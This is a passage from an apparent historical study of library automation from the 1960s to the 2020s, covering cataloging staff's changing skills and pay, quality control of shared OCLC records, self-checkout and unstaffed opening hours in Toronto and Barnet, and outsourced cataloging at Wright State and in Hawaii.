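| Librarians | 3 | 1 |
| Score of a librarian's job | 5 | 4.5 |
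| Clerks | 3 | 3 |
| Score of a clerk's job | 1 | 2 |
| Average score for the department | 3 | 2.6 |

Each clerk's job is now more skilled, but the department's average skill level has fallen, mainly because it lost two of its most skilled posts. If the network had also eliminated two of the clerks' posts by ending most of the typing, the average would have risen to 3.25. Whether average skill falls therefore depends on which jobs disappear as well as on how the remaining jobs change.

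The librarians' job also becomes less skilled in this example, but that doesn't have to happen. A librarian who cataloged only the books that nobody else could might have harder work than before, and several cataloging heads told Mohr and Schuneman that their librarians now had more time for complex material. The two librarians no longer in cataloging might also have moved to another department, and the library would then have kept their skill.

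The term "deskilling" fairly describes the loss of skilled posts in cataloging departments that did not replace their librarians between 1975 and 2000, but it is a poor description of what happened to Indiana's support staff. None of the surveys measured the average skill of a whole department, so we don't know how often that average fell.

### Pay and recognition

Some support staff got promotions or raises for their new duties, but many libraries did not tie pay to the work. In 1990, 91 per cent of ARL members and 30 per cent of the broader sample paid some support staff at least as much as a beginning librarian. This overlap does not show that pay had followed the new duties, because an assistant with twenty years' service could earn more than a new librarian without ever cataloging a book.

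The way universities set salaries made it hard for support staff's pay to keep up with their work. Oberg and colleagues found that about four libraries in five compared their support staff's pay with that of similar staff elsewhere on campus. Only 8 per cent of ARL members and 14 per cent of the other libraries compared it with librarians' pay. Oberg complains that personnel offices were matching increasingly complex library jobs with unrelated ones in food services and building maintenance. Job evaluation schemes also tend to reward supervision, so an assistant who gave up training student filers and learned to catalog films could have a harder job in the same pay grade.

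Paraprofessionals' pay overlapped with librarians' pay in 41 per cent of the libraries where at least a fifth of paraprofessionals were men, but in only 22 per cent of those where all paraprofessionals were women. Oberg and colleagues see this as an effect of working in a mostly female occupation. However, they did not adjust for library size, and the big research universities employed more men and were also more likely to report overlap, so some of the gap may come from the type of library.

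Mohr and Schuneman asked cataloging heads how support staff had reacted to doing original cataloging. Of the 53 who answered, 39 reported positive reactions, seven negative and seven mixed. The heads were describing their own employees, who might have answered differently. Resentment at doing professional work for lower pay came up repeatedly. Richard Dougherty, a library director, had warned in 1977 that rewards often did not keep pace with the duties librarians were handing over.

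Support staff were less satisfied with their jobs than librarians were, but this was already true before cataloging moved to them. Lynch and Verdin found the difference at three university libraries in 1971–72, when OCLC's online system was just starting, and found much the same difference when they repeated the study in the 1980s. At the University of California, Kreitz and Ogden later found that 76 per cent of librarians and 50 per cent of library assistants chose one of the two highest ratings for job satisfaction.

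Promotion often stopped at the boundary between support staff and librarians. Only 9 per cent of ARL members in the 1990 survey said they gave preference for librarian posts to former support staff who had earned the degree. In the late 1990s the University of New Mexico raised its formal education requirements for higher support posts and stopped accepting experience as a substitute. Bordeianu and Seiser, who worked there, called the result a "sheepskin ceiling". Employees who had worked their way up kept their posts, but some would no longer have qualified for them. Other research libraries put more weight on experience. Of the 58 that answered Bordeianu and Seiser's survey, 26 did not count college education towards the minimum requirements for copy catalogers.

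In 1997 a support staff group within the American Library Association asked paraprofessionals about their main concerns. Zhu reports that the top three were poor prospects for advancement, pay that did not match their education and responsibilities, and a lack of training. An affiliate of the association introduced a voluntary national certificate for support staff in 2010, but employers did not have to pay more to those who earned it.

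Librarians were also less likely than support staff to have their output counted. In a 2008 survey of catalogers at ARL libraries, reported in Cox and Myers's *What is a Professional Cataloger?*, 55 per cent of the professionals said that nobody measured their work by quantity, while about half of the support staff had theirs counted. Support staff were still taking on work once considered the responsibility of librarians, according to 44 of the 50 libraries in ARL's *Talent Management* (2014).

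## Who checked the shared records, 1980 to 2010

In 1980, a copy cataloger's corrections to an OCLC record still reached only her own library. Suppose the library that first entered *A Documentary History of Chinese Communism* had typed the heading as "Communism—Chile". In a card catalog, the error would have hidden only that library's copy from readers who looked under China, but in a shared database it would also have hidden the book at every library that copied the record without noticing. The Library of Congress's printed cards had also spread mistakes, but they came from a single expert supplier, while an OCLC record could come from any member.

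The database also made mistakes easier to trace, because staff at any terminal in the network could see which library had made a record.

### Hafter's interviews

Sociologists had found that people in other occupations tended to lose professional status and control over standards when their work became more visible. In *Born-Again Cataloging in the Online Networks*, Hafter asked whether this was happening to catalogers. In 1983 and 1984 she held 68 long interviews with catalogers, library administrators and the staff responsible for quality at OCLC and two smaller networks. Most took place at six academic libraries on the west coast, including Stanford and Berkeley, each with a budget of more than $1 million.

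The catalogers worked alone and rarely met students or professors, so they could judge their work only by the cataloging rules and the approval of other catalogers. Many welcomed the larger audience the networks gave them. Those at Berkeley were sorry that their initials did not go into the network with their records, because other libraries could credit only Berkeley rather than the individual cataloger.

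Some departments kept blacklists of libraries whose records they would not accept. Catalogers took more interest in their white lists, which named libraries whose records needed little or no revision and libraries that were especially good at cataloging certain materials, such as music scores. Most thought other departments' white lists would contain the same names, although they had never compared lists. With a white list, a department could save its checking for the records most likely to need it. The risk was that nobody would look for mistakes in a trusted library's records.

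A cataloger who found an error in the shared database could report it, with evidence. OCLC's regional networks examined the evidence and kept files on the people who sent in reports. They then looked up the records those catalogers had created and invited the best catalogers onto advisory committees, which often led to places on national committees. Catalogers had previously become nationally known by heading a large department, publishing articles or winning appointment to committees, but some could now do so by cataloging well and finding other people's mistakes.

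Catalogers did not always take correction calmly. Some compiled long, indexed files to prove that their records were right. At one network, the arguments strained the quality staff so much that managers told them to take biofeedback classes during working hours. The chief reviser at another network divided catalogers into dancers, who accepted changes for the sake of consistency, and fencers, who contested every one. The fencers were usually better known, and the reviser often noted them as possible committee members. A few catalogers used error reports to disparage rival departments, particularly at universities that were also football rivals. The networks checked the evidence, which therefore protected libraries from unfair reports as well as the database from errors.

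Hafter concluded that the networks had given a small group of master catalogers national influence, which they used to press for detailed records and strict standards. The vast majority of catalogers faced the threat of job loss and a shift to more standardised, routine work. Many still put more hope in the master catalogers than in their own departments. A cataloger at San Francisco State said that "most libraries don't care anymore" but that the networks at least had some interest in finding errors.

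Her account of how catalogers gained influence is convincing, because the network staff who chose them described the process to her. However, she met many of the master catalogers at a conference on quality control, where people were probably more enthusiastic about standards than average. She did not measure whether the records had improved. She also gives no figures for lost jobs and does not separate job losses caused by the networks from those caused by tight budgets.

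### Who could change a record

In 1983 OCLC set up a programme called Enhance, which let selected libraries correct the shared records. Until then only OCLC's own staff could do so, except for records of serials. Enhance gave that authority to cataloging departments that OCLC already knew did the best work. Hafter dates the start of the programme, with twenty libraries, to December 1983, while OCLC's *Quality Assurance* states that the first twenty received their invitations in May 1984.

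A cataloger in an Enhance library locked the record so that nobody else could change it while she edited it, then replaced the old version. The next library to copy the record got the corrected one. OCLC authorised libraries separately for each format, such as books or maps, and most of these libraries were still authorised for only one format in 2001, according to OCLC (2001).

The power to correct had limits. Weitz, a database specialist at OCLC, gave correctors two principles, one of which was "First, do no harm." That meant, among other things, never removing correct information. OCLC's current rules also forbid replacing a record solely to change a matter of judgement, such as the choice of call number. If one library had classed Brandt's book with Chinese history and another preferred to class it with communism, the first number would stay. This prevents two experts from endlessly undoing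 each other's work. It also means that correctors deal best with errors they can prove, and a defensible but unhelpful class number may survive.

Duplicate records were another problem because a correction to one did not reach the other. In a 1987 survey, OCLC's users ranked duplicates as the most serious of seven quality problems. *Improving WorldCat quality* (Weitz, 2020) describes the software that OCLC introduced in June 1991 to merge them. It compared fourteen elements of each pair of records for books, including author, title, date and number of pages, and calculated a similarity score. It merged pairs that reached 0.94 out of 1, unless it found one of about a dozen warning signs, such as conflicting dates. The software had removed almost 1.6 million duplicates by 2005.

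OCLC's staff tested the replacement software more carefully. Between May 2009 and January 2010 it processed about 500,000 records and merged roughly 15,000 duplicates, and staff examined every merge. They separated the records it had wrongly combined and adjusted the program to avoid repeating the mistake. The software finished its first pass through the whole database in September 2011, having deleted 5.1 million duplicates.

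### The Program for Cooperative Cataloging

Enhance libraries corrected records already in the database. The Library of Congress, the networks and other partners created the Program for Cooperative Cataloging (PCC) in February 1995 to get records right when catalogers first made them. The PCC took in NACO, an older project for names that began in 1977, when the Library of Congress and the US Government Printing Office agreed to keep a common authority file.

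A NACO record for Benjamin Schwartz would give the agreed form of his name, other forms readers might look for, and the source where the cataloger found his middle name or year of birth. Catalogers elsewhere could use the agreed form without repeating the search, and anyone who doubted it could check the source. *NACO Libraries Contribute 100,000 Name Authority Records in FY 1996* (Library of Congress Information Bulletin, 1996) counted 203 participating libraries. In the year to September 2008, members added 200,868 new name records.

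The authority file also made automatic correction possible. In 1993, OCLC's software was working through 28 million catalog records, linking variant names and subjects to the correct forms, and OCLC expected at least five million corrections (Nelson 1993, *OCLC News*). The software could recognise a variant only if a cataloger had already established the right form.

PCC members did not have to make all their catalog records to the PCC's standard. Records that were made to it carried the code "pcc", so other libraries could tell that the headings had authority records. Copy catalogers could therefore trust a particular record without trusting everything its library produced.

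Some of the people making these records were support staff. At Columbia University, librarians trained seven copy catalogers to catalog fiction, poetry and drama to the PCC standard and to draft authority records for the authors. Gelber and Kandarasheva report that a reviewer received each book with a printout of the proposed name record, and discussed any changes with the copy cataloger before adding the name to the national file. Columbia chose literature because most of it needed no subject headings and was easier to classify. Copy catalogers made 21.6 per cent of the library's PCC records in 2008–10. Columbia put the work in the highest grade of their union's pay scale. Four of the seven later graduated from library school and became professional catalogers. Gelber and Kandarasheva judge the records to be high quality but give no error rate.

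### The Library of Congress stops checking series

Brandt's book belonged to a series from Harvard's Russian Research Center. Publishers often print a series title differently from one volume to the next, so catalogers made authority records for series as well as for names. In 1994 the Library of Congress considered giving up this work, but Thomas (1994), in *LC Decision on Series Authorities*, announced that the Library would continue it and train more libraries to share it.

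Twelve years later, the Library of Congress changed its mind. On 20 April 2006 it announced that its catalogers would copy the series title from the book but no longer look up or establish an agreed form (Persing 2006, *LC to stop creating series authority records*). Managers argued that keyword searching had become good enough and that the time saved outweighed the harm. They had not consulted other libraries, and gave them eleven days' notice, later extended to 1 June. Fineberg reports that nearly 4,000 people signed a petition against the decision. Michael Gorman, president of the American Library Association, wrote that keyword searching was not an adequate substitute, especially as names changed and errors accumulated.

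The Program for Cooperative Cataloging (PCC) took no position on the Library of Congress's series practice. Its policy committee explained in the *PCC Series Statement* that membership was voluntary and that the Library had the same right as any other member to set its own practice. OCLC let every library with full cataloging rights edit the series fields in the Library's records.

Other members made more series records, but not enough to replace the lost ones. The figures come from the announcement and the Library of Congress' *Program for Cooperative Cataloging Statistics* (2008 and later).

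| Year to September | Library of Congress | Other PCC members | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2004 | 8,770 | 9,453 | 18,223 |
| 2007 | Stopped | 10,465 | 10,465 |
| 2008 | Stopped | 12,536 | 12,536 |
| 2012 | Stopped | 12,585 | 12,585 |
| 2013 | Stopped | 9,323 | 9,323 |

By 2008 the other members were making 3,083 more series records a year than in 2004, which replaced about a third of the Library's former output. The drop in 2013 may have had little to do with series, because members' new name records and catalog records also fell that year. The figures do not include the number of new series that publishers started, so some of the missing records may not have been needed.

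Individual libraries noticed little extra work. Sapon-White, head of cataloging at Oregon State University, examined the 53,911 records his library added between June 2006 and December 2007. Only 977 had a series title without a link to an agreed form. Of those, 625 came from the Government Printing Office and 60 were Library of Congress records made under the new policy. Checking and fixing all 977 took about two hours a month. Sapon-White points out that other libraries may have repaired many of the Library of Congress's records before Oregon State copied them, so his figure cannot show how much work the decision created across the network.

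Many libraries used software to match series titles against the authority file and reported that it worked well. But a Program for Cooperative Cataloging (PCC) task force warned in the *Discussion Paper on PCC Series Policies and Practices* (2007) that fewer new authority records would leave the software less to match against. At Oregon State, the file already had records for 56 per cent of the series titles, but someone still had to decide on the agreed form for the rest.

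The decision also weakened the PCC's standard. The Library of Congress (2006) stopped putting the "pcc" code on its records for books because it no longer checked series, so the PCC lost its largest supplier of approved records. In August 2008 the PCC's steering committee overruled the task force and made series authority work optional for everyone. One reason, Mugridge (2008) explained for the committee, was that the old rule kept the Library's records out of the programme. The committee also wanted to attract more members, especially abroad. From then on, copy catalogers could not tell from the code whether anyone had checked the series.

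### How well the checking worked

In *The Effectiveness of Copy Cataloging at Eliminating Typographical Errors* (2002), Beall and Kafadar tested how many typing errors libraries corrected when they copied records. They found 100 OCLC records containing errors such as "Phillipines" and "reseach", and looked up each record in the catalogs of five libraries that had copied it. The libraries had corrected 179 of the 500 copies, or 35.8 per cent. Since all 100 errors were still in OCLC's database, none of those corrections had reached the shared record. The sample left out errors that someone had already removed from the database, so it probably makes the system as a whole look worse than it was.

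Their appendix lists the field in which each error occurred. Libraries had corrected 45 per cent of the copies with errors in name and subject headings, but only 28 per cent of those with errors in the main title. One likely reason is that staff or software could compare a heading with the authority file, whereas someone checking a title had to compare it with the book or notice the error unaided.

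Libraries sent OCLC 65,516 error reports in a single year, including reports of duplicates, according to Associates (2005). Many catalogers were therefore checking the records, but the count doesn't measure what share of the errors they found.

Open records, library codes and agreed rules let a cataloger in one state find a mistake, trace it to a library in another and prove that it was wrong. OCLC's members had all of these in the 1970s but still had to correct the same error separately in each library. They needed the power to change the shared record, so that one cataloger's correction could serve everyone. In 2009 OCLC extended that power to all members with full cataloging rights, at first as an experiment, though it kept tighter limits on PCC records. It reports that members corrected more records and did so sooner. These members already had access to the records and rules, so their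 new power is the most plausible explanation, but OCLC gives no figures and does not say how many new errors members introduced.

Even a library with the right to correct shared records had to pay for all the staff time itself, while most of the benefit went to others. After 2006, PCC members had the rules, the training and the right to correct series fields, but they replaced only part of the work that the Library of Congress had given up. By 2020, according to Weitz, about a dozen OCLC employees looked after the quality of nearly 475 million catalog records. Software did much of the correcting, but for errors that could be fixed only by looking at the book, OCLC still relied on catalogers paid by its members.

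## Lending desks, self-service and support staff, 1960 to 2026

A mistake in a lending record did less damage than one in a shared catalog record because it usually affected one library and one borrower, who had good reason to complain. Lending was also far more repetitive, since a library cataloged a book once but might lend it a hundred times. Libraries could therefore gain a lot by automating the lending desk, and they didn't need other libraries to agree on a format first.

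### Punched cards and barcodes

Lending desks used machines before they used computers. In 1932 the library supplier Gaylord Brothers introduced an electric machine that recorded the borrower's number on the book's card, according to the American Library Association. Clerks still filed the cards. *The use of punched cards in US libraries and documentation centers, 1936-1965* (Williams, 2002) found that academic and public libraries were slower than specialist libraries to adopt punched cards, which a machine could sort.

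Pizer's *A Mechanized Circulation System* describes a library where a machine read the borrower's number from an embossed identity card and punched it into a loan card. A computer later prepared the overdue notices. The system removed much of the copying and sorting but gave staff the new task of keying in some of the data by hand. Brennan recalls in *Columbia Library Automation* that Columbia University's first system produced a list of loans, sorted by call number, which arrived the next day. By the summer of 1970 Columbia had terminals that read a punched card kept in each book, and its staff were busy inserting the cards.

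Automation could save labour and still cost more. Kimber (1968), in *The cost of an on‐Line circulation system*, forecast that a computer system at Queen's University would cut the staff time spent on circulation by 45 per cent but raise the cost of each loan from 8.2 pence under the manual system to 9.4 pence. The change would pay for itself only if computers became cheaper or wages rose.

Barcodes and online files removed most of the remaining paperwork. An assistant scanned a label on the borrower's card and another on the book, and the computer recorded the loan immediately. It also worked out the due date and showed whether the borrower owed a fine or another reader had reserved the book. Staff no longer had to search separate files, but they still handled every book, reshelved returns and dealt with borrowers who disputed a fine. New tasks included labelling the whole collection and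 keeping the desk running when the computer failed.

### Library assistants at South Bank

In 1985 Sykes interviewed library assistants at South Bank Polytechnic in London about their first computer system. Sykes (1991), in *Automation and Non-Professional Staff*, reports that some had lost sleep before it started. Few had worried about redundancy, probably because senior managers had reassured staff about their jobs. The assistants were much more afraid of being unable to work the system or of destroying data by accident.

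The assistants' training did little to help them. An employee of the computer company gave half-day demonstrations to large groups, which left the assistants hardly any time to try the system themselves. The supplier's manual listed commands alphabetically, which was little use to someone who didn't know which command she needed. Assistants wrote their own instructions on scraps of paper, and one crossed out "bibliographic query" in the counter manual and wrote "find a book" instead.

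Sykes asked the assistants whether the skill, thought or interest in their jobs had changed, and none thought it had. The computer had taken over some tasks entirely, such as compiling overdue notices, and made others faster. Sykes argues that the theory of deskilling does not fit these jobs well, because the assistants had always worked within fixed rules. However, some skills lost their value. An assistant who could sort quickly through a hundred cards might now have to ask a newcomer for help.

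The assistants disagreed about whether their jobs had become more enjoyable. Students could use public terminals to see what they had borrowed and to reserve books, so they had less reason to speak to the staff. Assistants who had chosen library work for the contact with people missed the interruptions, while those who took most pride in working efficiently were glad to lose them. Sykes admits that the study, a library school project, probably lacked rigour, but the difference between the two groups would be easy to miss in a survey that reported only average satisfaction.

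Other British libraries handled the change differently. Kingston Polytechnic let three assistants and a librarian decide how to use its new system, and they trained their colleagues. At Hatfield Polytechnic, a more advanced system increased borrowing and therefore the assistants' workload. After a painful adjustment, most of the circulation staff took pride in the system's success. Sykes credits their pride partly to managers who praised them for that success. Hertfordshire County Council put assistants who used automated systems on a longer pay scale.

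### Terminals in Wisconsin

Palmini, in *The Impact of Computerization on Library Support Staff*, surveyed more than 200 support staff in Wisconsin's academic libraries in early 1992. She was a library assistant herself, at the University of Wisconsin's Stevens Point campus. Circulation staff were the largest group, at 24 per cent of respondents, followed by cataloging staff at 21 per cent.

Half of the respondents spent more than half their working day at a terminal, and a fifth spent more than three-quarters of it there. Some complained of eyestrain and of pain from repetitive movements. Thirty-eight per cent said training was inadequate, and many said they had no time to learn new systems. The table gives their answers, in per cent, about what had changed since their libraries brought in computers.

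| | Improved | About the same | Worsened or not improved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Job satisfaction | Over 50 | 32 | 13 |
| Time taken by the computerised part of the job | 39 | 26 | 36 |
| Overall effectiveness | 64 | 18 | 18 |

Many more respondents felt effective than felt they were saving time. Palmini attributes this to their thinking of the service as a whole, including better catalog records and easier searching for readers. Growing demand also absorbed some of the time saved. One respondent who handled interlibrary loans was getting more done, but the volume had risen by almost 600 per cent. Another wrote, "I'm getting more done, but working much harder."

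When asked what frustrated them most, 26 per cent of respondents named the computer being down and 21 per cent named overwork or short staffing. Forty-three per cent said their greatest satisfaction came from helping readers and working with people, while only 11 per cent named anything about computers. The South Bank assistants had also valued contact with readers, which self-service would later reduce further.

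The survey probably gives a fair picture of the smaller campuses, where 80 per cent replied, but only 30 per cent replied at Madison and Milwaukee, the two largest. Palmini recruited the few respondents from private colleges at a support staff conference, where people were perhaps unusually committed to their jobs. The survey also missed staff who had left because they disliked the computers. Palmini did not break down satisfaction by department, so the survey cannot show whether lending staff were happier than catalogers.

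### Self-checkout and automatic sorting

At a self-checkout machine, borrowers scan their own cards and books. Radio-frequency identification (RFID) makes this easier because each book carries a tag with a small chip, and the machine can read several tags at once without anyone lining up a barcode. When books are returned, a sorting machine identifies each one, cancels the loan and sends the book along a conveyor to the right cart.

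Toronto Public Library opened its first self-service branch in 2004 and eventually put self-checkout in every branch and sorting machines in thirteen. Its report *RFID Circulation, Sorters and Online Fines Payment* (2014) estimated that self-checkout saved the labour of 60.8 full-time posts and the sorting machines another 21, for a total of 81.8. The library used 46.5 of these to open branches for an extra 177.5 hours a week in total, and the other 35.3 to reduce its budget in 2012 and 2013. These figures are managers' estimates of labour they no longer needed, and do not show how many people left.

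The pressure to cut the budget came from the city, which set Toronto Public Library a target of a 10 per cent reduction, or $17 million, for 2012. The library's proposed savings included cutting about 50 full-time posts through technology, consolidation and fewer managers and support staff. Late in 2011, with the mayor, Rob Ford, still demanding cuts, the chief librarian proposed saving $500,000 over two years by replacing staff with sorters. She also proposed taking $2.8 million from programmes and $3 million from the collections budget (Price, 2011, *Cuts to Service, New Fines Proposed to Slash Toronto Library Budget*). The library would have had to find the money even without the machines, but they made lending posts easier to cut.

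The King County Library System, around Seattle, commissioned a study of how sorting machines changed daily work. *Cost Comparison of Automated versus Manual Materials Handling Operations* (Ayre, 2009) compared two libraries that each checked in about 1,850 items a day. Kent, which had no sorting machine, scheduled 142 staff hours a week for checking in and sorting. Federal Way, which had one, scheduled 86 hours, including 68 for feeding items into the machine and 18 for a new job, the "rover", who changed full carts and watched for jams. Neither total includes shelving, which took as long as before.

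Borrowers at Kent also asked desk staff to check in books on the spot as many as 315 times a day, because returned books could wait in the back room while still showing on their accounts. At Federal Way, where the machine gave borrowers a receipt, staff got about five such requests a day. If each request took a minute, the difference was up to about five hours of desk time a day.

Ayre had no figures from before the sorter arrived, so some of the gap may reflect differences in management. She put Federal Way's total advantage at $228,605 a year, but more than a third of that was the estimated cost of borrowers' wasted trips, which would not appear in the library's budget. The 56 hours a week are better evidence of the sorter's effect on staffing.

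### Why borrowers could take over lending

Self-checkout shifts part of the old task to borrowers, who now handle and scan the books without pay. Libraries could not have handed cataloging to them in the same way, because they would have needed to know the rules, the subject headings and the library's other books. To check out a book, they only need to follow instructions on a screen, because the computer already contains the rules on loan periods and limits. They also have a reason to check the result, since they may have to pay if the machine fails to record a return.

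Lending required little professional judgement and had long been support staff's work, so librarians had no jurisdiction to defend. But support staff lost conversations at the desk, which had given many of them their greatest satisfaction, and their posts depended partly on the number of books they handled.

The savings also depended on how busy a branch was. Toronto cut no posts at its smaller branches after introducing self-checkout, because lending took up too little of the staff's time. Even a quiet branch needs somebody there while it is open, to help people, keep order and respond to accidents. Faster machines do not reduce that minimum, which a library can avoid only by opening without staff.

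### Opening without staff

Denmark opened its first library with unstaffed hours in 2004, and by 2017 about 180 of its 450 libraries had them. These figures come from a Canadian Union of Public Employees briefing included in the Toronto Public Library Workers Union's *Swansea and Todmorden Open Facility Pilot Project* (2017). Registered borrowers let themselves in with a library card, and often a code, and use self-checkout. Cameras cover the building. The first North American library to use the system, in Gwinnett County, Georgia, admitted adults from eight to ten in the morning for a one-time fee of $5.

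Toronto and the London borough of Barnet used this technology in very different ways. The table shows weekly opening hours. Barnet's later figures are what the council planned in 2015.

| | Staffed, before | Staffed, after | Unstaffed, before | Unstaffed, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Swansea Memorial, Toronto, 2022–23 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 33 |
| Todmorden Room, Toronto, 2022–23 | 32 | 32 | 25 | 36 |
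| Barnet, 14 libraries | 634.5 | 188 | One trial | 656 |

Barnet planned for volunteers to help during 60 of its libraries' 656 unstaffed hours and to run four of the libraries for at least 60 more. *Barnet's Future Library Service* (2015), an analysis of the plan by the trade union Barnet UNISON, put the staff reduction at 52 of 114 full-time posts, or 46 per cent. Barnet UNISON (2016) gave the same percentage in March 2016, a month before the council approved its changes.

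Barnet Council aimed to save £2.85 million, two-thirds of the library service's operating budget, and told residents that the changes would contribute £2.2 million towards closing its budget gap. Unstaffed opening let it cut staff without reducing opening hours. The effect of unstaffed opening on posts cannot be separated from that of the budget cut, because the council adopted them as one plan. Toronto and Barnet fit well with Graham's 1988 conclusion that automation was a catalyst for change in libraries rather than its instigator, and that managers chose how to organise work around it.

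In *Service Hour Enhancements at Swansea Memorial and Todmorden Room Branches* (2022), managers at Toronto Public Library argued that self-service hours gave more people access at no extra cost. They pointed to people with several jobs and those who found repeated journeys difficult, and noted that 29 per cent of self-service users were 65 or older. Borrowers had used the service more than 3,000 times in 2019 and were very positive about it in a survey.

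The union had opposed the trial in 2017, even though managers promised that nobody would lose a job or hours. It argued that the scheme would reduce openings for future workers, deskill the service and put readers at risk. It also predicted that the city would press to expand the scheme once it saw the savings. A poll commissioned by the union found that people would not send their children or parents to a library without staff. The library had surveyed people who had chosen to use unstaffed hours, so its results do not really conflict with the poll.

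The expansion of unstaffed hours that the union feared has not happened in Toronto. The library still offers them at only two branches, and in 2025 it hired 250 people to open all 100 branches on Sundays, according to the Urban Libraries Council's *Open Hours Expansion* (2025). The union's contract may have helped prevent the expansion. In 2017 it required staff at the desk in any branch open after 8.30 p.m., and Toronto Public Library (2026) left late-night opening out of a plan for longer hours because the current agreement did not provide for it.

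In Barnet, more of the union's fears came true. The council hired security guards for the unstaffed hours, and they ended up helping borrowers with the doors, self-checkout machines and printers. A remote operator watched the cameras and could speak to people in the building. Children could not come in alone until their final year of compulsory schooling, when they needed permission from a parent and confirmation from their school. Access to toilets was limited. These details come from *Local inquiry into library provision in Barnet* (Ellis, 2019), the letter in which the responsible minister declined to order an inquiry.

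Ellis accepted that the service was still comprehensive and efficient, as the law required. Total opening hours had risen from 634.5 to 839.5 a week, though the council had planned 904. The council also told him that over two-thirds of active borrowers had registered for self-service, based on 36,964 registrations in February 2019 and 53,273 people who had used their cards in the year to March 2018. Some of those who registered may not have been among these borrowers, and some may not have come in during unstaffed hours.

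An independent review commissioned by the council was less favourable. The review's director told councillors that self-service opening was unpopular, that the age limit kept young people out and that the limited staffed hours made many people feel less secure. One councillor quoted the review's finding that the cut in staffed hours had "gone too far", according to the minutes in Barnet Council's *Independent Evaluation of the Library Service*. Book borrowing had fallen, but the council's visitor figures were too incomplete to show how many people had stopped coming.

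By contrast, Sutton, also in London, had very few incidents during unstaffed hours, according to the Local Government Association's *Transforming Sutton Council's libraries offer*. In County Offaly in Ireland, however, the authorities suspended 111 memberships after borrowers broke the rules, and the union briefing lists letting in unauthorised people as a typical problem. With no staff at the door who could stop these people, cameras mostly helped to identify them afterwards.

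In 2025 Barnet cut unstaffed hours at the four libraries with the largest service from fifteen hours a day to twelve, partly to reduce heating and lighting costs and save about £15,000 a year on security (Howarth, 2025, *Library opening hours slashed and mobile service axed amid council cost-cutting*). Few people had come in the early morning or late evening. In Barnet Council's *Proposed changes to the Library Service, Budget Consultation 2025/2026* (2025), about three-quarters of respondents supported more staffed hours, and the council agreed to look into providing them.

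## Contracted-out cataloging and purchased systems, 1990 to 2026

In the 1990s some libraries began to buy much of their cataloging from outside companies, a practice librarians call outsourcing. Libraries that shared the MARC format, the Library of Congress's subject headings and a common set of rules needed nearly the same record for the same book, so a contractor could prepare the record anywhere and send it to the library electronically.

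### Buying records with the books

OCLC sold cataloging in two forms. Under its TechPro service, OCLC staff cataloged books to a library's specifications, including books that had no record yet. PromptCat, which OCLC unveiled in 1993, automated the search for existing records. It worked with approval plans, under which a bookseller picks out new books that fit a library's stated interests and sends them without waiting for individual orders. The bookseller sent OCLC a list of the books, and OCLC sent the matching records to the library, so library staff did not have to look for them at a terminal.

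Libby and Caudle's *A Survey on the Outsourcing of Cataloging in Academic Libraries* cites an early criticism that 50 to 80 per cent of PromptCat's records were incomplete. The Library of Congress had made these records before the books were published, so someone still had to add details from the finished book, such as the number of pages. OCLC and the bookseller Yankee Book Peddler later set up a service to complete them. Michigan State University sent 90 per cent of its approval books straight from the acquisitions department to labelling, and its copy catalogers moved on to harder material.

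Libby and Caudle surveyed American academic libraries in early 1997. Of the 117 that replied, 33 had outsourced cataloging, including six that had outsourced all of it. The most common reason, given by 23 libraries, was having too few staff to do the work in time. Only ten expected it to cost less. Seventeen got the result they wanted, twelve got it in part and four did not, but none ruled out outsourcing again. Most of these libraries seem to have used contractors to get through extra work, though some may have been short of staff because they had already cut posts.

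Outsourcing also explains little of the decline in cataloging staff at the 29 mid-sized American and Canadian academic libraries in Howley's *Change and Adaptation in the Technical Services*. Sixteen of them had fewer cataloging staff in 2003 than in 1989. Four of the 29 outsourced some cataloging, and only two of those had cut staff. The other fourteen libraries that cut staff did not outsource any cataloging, although several libraries in the study loaded vendors' records in bulk.

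### Wright State, 1993

Wright State University in Dayton, Ohio, contracted out all its cataloging to OCLC from 1 October 1993. Arnold Hirshon, the university librarian, believed it was the first major academic library in the United States to do so. College & Research Libraries News' *News from the Field* reported that the library cataloged 21,000 titles a year. The contract mostly replaced the work of copying existing records, since about 75 per cent of the records came from the Library of Congress or the National Library of Medicine and 20 per cent from other OCLC members. The remaining 5 per cent required original cataloging.

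The library eliminated eleven posts and expected to save $200,000 to $250,000 a year, or about $10 to $12 a title. It kept the savings and planned to spend them on materials, subscriptions and equipment. Hirshon said that productivity studies had prompted the decision. In a 1994 account, which Libby and Caudle summarise, Karen Wilhoit mentioned an unproductive staff, a backlog of 5,000 items and a lack of original cataloging. She judged that the contract had cut costs and delays without lowering quality.

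Shared records made the closure possible, but they had been available for two decades. Managers closed the department when they decided that a contractor could use the records more efficiently than their own staff. There was nothing in the announcement about what happened to the people in the eleven posts. The title of an article by Wilhoit (2003), in *Vendor provided technical services*, indicates that Wright State was using PromptCat ten years later.

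### Hawaii, 1996

Hawaii turned to a contractor because its public libraries faced a proposed cut of $3.5 million to their $18 million budget. Bart Kane, the state librarian, said the cut could have forced him to close 18 libraries and lay off 124 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A word of caution on pitfalls of privatization*. In 1996 he signed a five-year contract, worth about $11 million, for the book supplier Baker & Taylor to choose and buy the books for all 49 libraries. Kane put the saving at up to 40 per cent, but some observers thought there was none.

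Delays and legal challenges left Baker & Taylor without access to the libraries' database or descriptions of what each library needed when it bought 60,000 titles in less than two months. Librarians complained of cheap, unsuitable and duplicate books. A library in Honolulu could use a catalog record made in North Carolina, but whether a branch needed the book depended on its readers and on what it already owned. Kane thought these local differences mattered less than librarians claimed, because popular books were popular everywhere. Baker & Taylor's vice president said librarians should have kept some of the budget to spend themselves.

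Kane cancelled the contract in 1997. Baker & Taylor sued, and the state countersued for more than $700,000 it had paid in advance for books it never received. The state settled for $75,000 worth of books (Kua 1999, *State settles suit against book buyer for $75,000*). Virginia Lowell, who became state librarian after the Board of Education fired Kane, explained that the contract's wording did not support the state's case. In August 1999 a court ruled for the librarians' union in a separate suit and barred the library system from privatising book selection again without the legislature's permission (Adamski 1999, *Library systems book battle over*). State law now requires the system's own librarians to choose its books, though outside firms may supply them (Hawaii Revised Statutes, *Selection and acquisition of library books*).

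Lowell's first official act was to return selection to the local libraries. The libraries also had a backlog of materials that the public could not yet use, and in a 1998 audit the Hawaii State Auditor recommended redeploying catalogers to clear it. The library system then began setting up a central unit for acquisitions and cataloging. The auditor also told the library system to check regularly whether vendors had delivered what they promised, and to withhold payment if they had not. Kane later told the Bulletin des bibliothèques de France that he should have done more to train the staff and win their support, and should have specified the work more precisely.

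### Ohio State, 1995 to 2000

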